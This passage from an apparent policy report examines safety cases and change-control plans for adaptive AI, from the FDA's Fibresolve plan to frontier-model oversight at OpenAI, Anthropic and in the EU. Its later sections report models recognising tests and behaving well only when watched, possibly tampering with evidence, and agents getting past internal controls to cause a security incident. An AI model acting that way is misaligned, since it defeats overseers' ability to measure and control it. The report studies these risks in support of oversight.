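Imvaria tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original authorisation study, none of whose scans were in the training data. Sensitivity is the share of IPF patients the software flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag.

| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
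| Specificity | Above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Change in sensitivity | Less than 10 points worse | Baseline | 3.6 points better |
| Change in specificity | Less than 10 points worse | Baseline | 1.4 points better |

The new version must exceed each limit by enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. At the usual 5% significance level, it must flag at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients to show sensitivity above 30%, and leave at least 184 of the other 217 patients unflagged to show specificity above 80%. Version 2 passed every test.

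The improvement is small. The two versions disagreed about 10 patients, and the figures imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them and version 1 about 2. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference, but their test compares how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63. A test of which version was right more often would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

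If a version fails, Imvaria should keep the old one in use, since Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a process in which changes go ahead only when performance holds steady or improves. The FDA's summary does not specify whether Imvaria must report the failure or how many times it may try again on the same 300 patients.

Testing more versions on the same test set makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A version whose true sensitivity was only 30% would have roughly a 4% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If Imvaria tried ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about a third. The real figure would be lower, because versions tested on the same patients would tend to pass or fail together.

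Small losses could also add up over successive versions. The study compares version 2 with the version the FDA first authorised, whereas the FDA's summary calls for a comparison with "the prior version". Suppose a third version flags only 33 of the 83 IPF patients, missing 5 that version 2 found and finding 1 that it missed. The third version would probably just pass the 10-point test against version 2. A fourth version that lost as many again would fail, because 33 is already the minimum for the fixed 30% limit. Without that limit, the device could drift in the way that Denney and Pai worry about. The fixed limit therefore protects better against gradual decline than the comparison with the previous version does.

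### Old scans and a disputed standard

The test scans date from 2005 to 2018. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the review behind the first authorisation, warns that results from these scans may not apply to modern equipment. FDA required Imvaria to run a further study using modern scans, partly so that the company could update the label.

The plan deals with changes to the software, and the study deals with changes in the environment. If newer scanners made both versions less accurate, version 2 could still pass the plan's test by matching version 1 on the old scans. The test would not reveal the drop in accuracy, but the study might.

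The device's label also restricts it to scans with slices no more than 3 mm thick, and only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. For these patients, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76.0% to 90.4%. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that specificity exceeds 80% on the scans for which the FDA authorised the device. The result for all 300 patients is clearer partly because it includes 163 patients whose scans fall outside the label.

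The FDA had doubts about the original acceptance limits too. Its review describes the sensitivity target as doing no worse than a panel of five experts, not as exceeding 30%. The panel recognised only 13% of the IPF patients (about 11 of 83) because it used strict criteria, but it also wrongly diagnosed IPF in far fewer of the other patients than Fibresolve did. The FDA objected that Imvaria had compared sensitivity with the panel but specificity with a fixed 80%, which gave the device the easier comparison each time. It authorised Fibresolve anyway, finding a "small probable benefit" when specialists review the results.

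The plan applies the original statistical standards to later versions, so a regulator that accepts a weak standard for one version may be accepting it for all the versions that follow. Switching from the expert panel to 30% made the sensitivity test harder, but the public summary does not explain the change.

### What an assurance case would add

A change control plan has some of the parts of an assurance case. In Fibresolve's plan they correspond roughly as follows:

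| Assurance case | Fibresolve's plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version performs about as well as the old one or better, for the same use |
| Evidence | Results on the 300 test patients |
| Assumption | Those patients resemble today's patients |
| Argument | Brief notes on benefits, risks and safeguards |
| Response if the claim fails | Keep the previous version |

The plan also resembles the update rules in Habli's slides on dynamic safety cases, because both tie a measured result to a response agreed on beforehand. Unlike most of the research designs, the plan has legal force. Once the FDA has cleared it, Imvaria can rely on it to release a retrained network, whereas the FAA wants companies to assure each new version of a learned aviation system again.

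The public version of the plan contains very little argument, including for the limit of 10 percentage points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that Imvaria based this limit on the lower end of the uncertainty in version 1's performance, but that does not explain why patients would be safe if the software missed up to 10 more of every 100 people with the disease.

In an assurance case, somebody would have to write that reason down. It might be that specialists examine every patient anyway and the software can't rule out IPF. A reviewer could then ask whether busy specialists ignore an "Inconclusive" result. If hospital data showed that fewer of these patients were being sent for further tests, the claim would fail even if the network still passed every test in the plan.

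A narrow plan is easier to review because the FDA can check three kinds of change and a test procedure without first agreeing on a complete theory of why the device is safe.

### Safety cases for infusion pumps

The FDA already asks for full assurance cases for one kind of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's body. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In its 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, the FDA recommends that a company's submission include a safety assurance case showing that the pump deals adequately with the hazards of its intended use and surroundings.

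For example, a company might claim that the pump stops before a dangerous amount of air reaches the patient. It could support this with claims that a sensor detects bubbles, that the pump stops when the sensor detects one, and that an alarm calls a nurse. Tests of the sensor, the motor and the alarm would be the evidence.

FDA reviewers are therefore willing to assess a safety argument as well as test results. But the argument describes the design the company submits, and the guidance does not call for software to revise it while the pump is running. The FDA also does not include an assurance case among the three parts of a change control plan for AI, so its acceptance of structured arguments for pumps doesn't automatically extend to devices that learn.

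The two documents would work well together because the assurance case would let a reviewer judge the plan's limits by their effect on patients. Suppose the pump detects bubbles with a neural network that misses 1 in 1,000, and a separate sensor misses 1 in 100 of the bubbles the network misses (invented figures). Together they miss 1 in 100,000. A plan might permit retraining as long as the network misses no more than 2 in 1,000. The assurance case would show that this could double the combined rate to 2 in 100,000, and that the calculation holds only if the retrained network doesn't start missing the same bubbles as the sensor.

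### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before they put it on the market. Under Article 43(4), they must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, however, a change to the system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

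The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. This explanation resembles a Modification Protocol, but the Act does not require the FDA's three parts. The Act refers directly to continued learning, and its introductory text describes systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, so the exception can cover online learning as well as retraining.

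A hypothetical system that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. Its provider documents that the software will adjust its weights every week using recent hiring results and that its accuracy on a fixed test will stay between 80% and 90%. An update that moves accuracy from 84% to 86% falls within the exception. If accuracy drops to 78%, the change is outside the documented range, and it is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. As with the FDA's rule on departures from a plan, leaving the documented range does not by itself trigger a new assessment.

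Even an update within the range could be harmful. If employers mostly hire the people the software ranks highly, it will learn from its own earlier rankings and may reinforce a bias while its accuracy stays at 85%. The Act separately requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops, so they would need to measure bias as well as accuracy.

The provider of a job-ranking system normally carries out the assessment itself, so "approved in advance" can mean that the company approved its own plan. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but this is a weaker check than the FDA's review of Fibresolve's plan before Imvaria used it. An outside body helps assess some other systems, including certain uses of biometrics and products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law.

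The exception has had little practical effect so far because the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The EU's 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws that the Act lists.

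### Who may move the limit?

Both schemes let a system change within limits that stay fixed until somebody reviews them. This can cause problems when medical practice changes, as Fibresolve's test set shows. The FDA notes that imaging practices and guidelines for interpreting scans have changed significantly since doctors made the set's diagnoses, which raises doubts about whether those diagnoses match current practice.

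Suppose that specialists would now diagnose IPF in 10 of the 217 patients whom the test set labels as not having it. Also suppose that Imvaria retrains version 2 on recent diagnoses, and the new version flags all 10, none of whom version 2 had flagged. Under the old labels, these are 10 new errors, so the specificity falls from 191 to 181 of 217, below the required 184. The plan would therefore reject the new version for agreeing better with current specialists, although a version that repeated the outdated diagnoses would pass.

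An assurance case that could revise its own criteria would avoid this but create a worse problem, because a company whose new version misses the limit has a reason to decide that the limit was wrong. Denney and Pai guard against a similar temptation by requiring that a barrier's failures keep their approved definition. For the same reason, Imvaria should have to ask the FDA before relabeling the 10 patients.

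A company can include some revisions in the plan. The sensitivity target described in the FDA's review depended on an expert panel's performance. The panel followed guidelines from 2018, which doctors have since revised to allow a diagnosis from less definite scans. The FDA expects that a panel today might recognise more cases. If a plan required Imvaria to convene a new panel every two years and match its sensitivity, the target would rise as doctors improved, without a new submission each time.

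The FDA would still have to approve the method for choosing the panel and decide whether matching the panel's sensitivity is enough. It would also have to guard against the limit falling because the company chose a weaker panel, perhaps by keeping 30% as a minimum. A panel wouldn't help with other important changes, such as doctors paying less attention to the software's warnings, because the plan would contain no rule for them.

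## Safety cases for language models that keep changing

Imvaria could list its planned changes to Fibresolve because the software does one job. A large language model can write code, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and its developer can give it new tools between releases. AI companies and researchers are nevertheless trying to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

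In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) limit a safety case to "a given operational context", as engineers do in other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. For a language model, that context can change within weeks.

In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in a paper of that name, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, and demonstrated them on a claim about dangerous cyber capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines frontier safety cases from the standpoint of established safety engineering. Habli also worked on the 2015 proposal.

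### From a test result to a claim

An invented example, separate from the one by Cârlan and colleagues, shows how a test result could reopen part of a case. A developer's argument about cyberattacks runs as follows:

- Claim 1: releasing the model does not make serious cyberattacks significantly more likely.
- Claim 2, which supports claim 1: the model cannot carry out such an attack. Evidence: it solved 2 of 50 test tasks. The developer will treat the claim as false if a version solves 5 or more.
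- Assumption A: customers get the same model, with the same tools, as the testers had.
- Assumption B: the test shows what the model can do.

The developer then adds a tool that lets the model run programs, and in a new test the model solves 9 tasks. Claim 2 is false and claim 1 has lost its only support. Claims about other dangers may still hold, but somebody has to check whether the tool affects them too.

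Chance is an unlikely explanation. A model that still had a 4% chance of solving each task would reach the threshold of 5 in only about 5% of tests, and would almost never reach 9.

The new score came late, though. Assumption A failed when the developer switched on the tool, so the developer should have reopened the case then, before any customer used the tool. A developer who waits for a bad score can miss the failure if nobody has scheduled the test.

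The repair is also harder than in the earlier examples. Denney and Pai could put a new probability on a barrier and keep the argument. Here the argument was that the model is safe because it lacks an ability, which it now has. The developer can remove the tool or gather different evidence for a new argument, for example that safeguards prevent misuse. AISI similarly says that capability tests alone can rule out severe risks, such as losing control of an AI system, only while models lack the capabilities involved.

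In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of cyber capability and required its strictest security safeguards for work involving them. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. The old safeguards worked as well as before, but the finding about capability meant they were no longer enough.

### What carries over from vehicles and aircraft

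The threshold of 5 tasks works like a safety performance indicator under UL 4600, because crossing it falsifies a particular claim. Recording which version produced each result is as useful for a language model as for a robotaxi.

The three kinds of change are still worth separating. A new model version counts as retraining. New users and new methods of attack are changes in the environment. A new tool changes the system around the model but not the weights, so checking the model's version would not reveal it.

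The operational design domain is much harder to transfer to language models. A robotaxi company can keep its cars out of snow and use software to check for it. A developer can restrict who uses a language model and which tools it has, but within those limits people can ask for almost anything. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not help much, because nearly every long request is new in some way and most are harmless.

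Use can therefore reveal problems that nobody tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards, and then restored limited access. This is the cycle that Habli described for dynamic safety cases, except that OpenAI does not present it as a change to a written argument.

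It is also hard to measure how often failures happen. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company warned that the reports are not a full list and do not show how often such behaviour happens. An indicator needs that frequency, because six cases would be a rate of 6 per million if they came from a million sessions, but 600 per million if they came from 10,000. A single report can still disprove a claim that something never happens.

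### When a model recognises a test

A language model might behave differently in a test because it has recognised the test. A taxiing network does not do this, although it may do worse on a real runway than in a simulator. Suppose a language model behaves badly in 1% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of its tests as tests, and behaves well whenever it does (invented figures). If the other tests resemble ordinary tasks, it will behave badly in 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% of all tests. A safety case based on these tests would understate the rate of bad behaviour by a factor of five.

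More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. A dynamic case has the same weakness if its updates come from tests, because each new result repeats the error. Data from ordinary use are less prone to this error.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that models can recognise tests. OpenAI advises developers to track this ability and to set thresholds that block further work, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned AI (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend), partly because models are increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". For models capable of automating research, Anthropic recommends that any analysis of threats from AI examine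 whether the models could have tampered with the evidence.

These replies are sensible, but neither fully solves the problem. The recognition rate is itself measured by testing, and a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Aviation engineers normally focus on the risks a neural network poses after installation, because a network that trains on stored images cannot cause a collision during training. Reinforcement learning for AI agents can pose risks during training because the model may use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past internal controls and caused a security incident at the software platform Hugging Face.

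OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

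A safety case for a training run resembles one for online learning because the weights change throughout the run. The model that acts on Thursday differs slightly from the one that testers examined on Monday. The argument therefore has to rely on limits that hold for every version during the run, much as Collins Aerospace relied on a monitor and a brake.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior leaders would review each case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

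Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. This would help keep a safety case current. If model A wrote some of the training data for model B, and engineers later find that A was misaligned, they would know to reopen B's case even if nobody has seen B misbehave.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider three-stage process covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The stages work like a rough operational design domain, defined by who uses the model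 and what it can access.

In the same post, OpenAI states that it has introduced safety cases. It does not appear to have published a complete one, so outsiders cannot check whether these documents connect claims to evidence or mostly list precautions. It is also unclear how early the practice began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. The report attributes the restart to tighter security and a ban on internet access, and does not mention a safety case. It adds that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

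The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines as far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on lists of risks, a weakness ReSonAte and ENTRUST share. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. In UL 4600's terms, attempts would be a leading indicator and completed incidents a lagging one, so counting attempts would give engineers an earlier warning.

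### Outside assessors with four claims to check

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. The terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, which it calls subversion, by examining four claims:

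- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are the clearest public sign of what an argument inside OpenAI's safety cases might look like, and each would need reassessment after different events. The first needs rechecking after every training run. A single confirmed attempt would falsify the third. The fourth mainly supports the third, because a record with no attempts is weak evidence if the company could not have detected them.

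Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. A four-month assessment can't cover a model that OpenAI retrains in the sixth month, unless later phases continue the work.

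### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, each report covers the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic must write a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. In the second case, it has 30 days from the finding to publish, so if the finding took 20 days of internal use, the analysis could appear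 50 days after the model went into use.

A series of small capability increases could avoid the first trigger. The comparison includes models that Anthropic has analysed in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, so the baseline can rise with each release. If five successive models were each 10% more capable than the last on a hypothetical scale, the fifth would be 61% more capable than the original model. The periodic reports limit this problem because they must assess the absolute level of risk, much as Fibresolve's fixed 30% limit guards against a series of small losses.

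When an old model gets a powerful new tool, the analysis might have to wait for the next periodic report, because both triggers concern the models themselves.

One rule in the policy does fit a dynamic safety case well. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. The next report discusses how those departures affected the risk. This keeps the assumptions about safeguards tied to what the company does, though a reader may learn of a departure months later.

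Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for "a strong argument" at each level of capability. This avoids committing to a bad test in advance, but lets the company decide afterwards what counts as strong. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's 10% trigger and the limits in Fibresolve's plan leave less to be decided afterwards.

The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative. It applies if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automated research is plausibly part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

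Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, must also approve it. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026, according to the policy's version history. Reviewers publish their opinion but cannot block a release.

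Anthropic published its first Risk Report along with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The reports give reasons as well as test results, but the policy does not require separate claims, each with its own evidence. When a test result changes, readers have to work out which conclusions depend on it. In the same commentary, also posted on the forum LessWrong, thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust.

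### Model reports under the EU code

Of the schemes discussed here, only the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), is backed by a regulator. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risk and treats testing as part of a model's whole lifecycle. The companies that sign it also recognise the need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. These provisions are separate from the AI Act's rule on predetermined changes, which concerns high-risk systems.

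A company that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a model report. The report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to conditional evidence, although the code does not require a tree of claims or software that checks the conditions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet these rules and a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. The second condition would cover the program-running tool in the cyber example, but Anthropic's triggers might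 not.

The code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to intervene by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. The AI Office does not necessarily accept the argument in a report it receives, whereas the FDA made a decision about Fibresolve's plan before Imvaria could use it. The AI Office does not appear to have announced that it accepts any company's model report as proof of safety.

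| | OpenAI's safety cases | Anthropic's Risk Reports | EU model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an update | Continuing a frontier training run; moving to the next stage | Three to six months passing; a significantly more capable or riskier model | Six-monthly check for the most capable models; further training or riskier integrations |
| Who reviews it | Senior leaders with vetoes; a board committee may oversee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders in some cases | The company; the AI Office receives it and can investigate |
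| Structured argument | Intended | Reasoned analysis, no required structure of claims | Written justification, no required structure of claims |
| Published | Guidelines, but apparently no complete case | Yes | Not required in full |

### A common trigger for every developer

Each company currently decides for itself when a model has become capable enough to need a new safety argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal for shared limits by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits.

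OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next,

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

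Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because developers can measure it throughout training without writing a new test for each danger. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. They also would not reflect the gain in the cyber example, where a tool raised the model's score from 2 tasks to 9 without changing its weights. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and only those evaluations could reopen the case after a change like that one.
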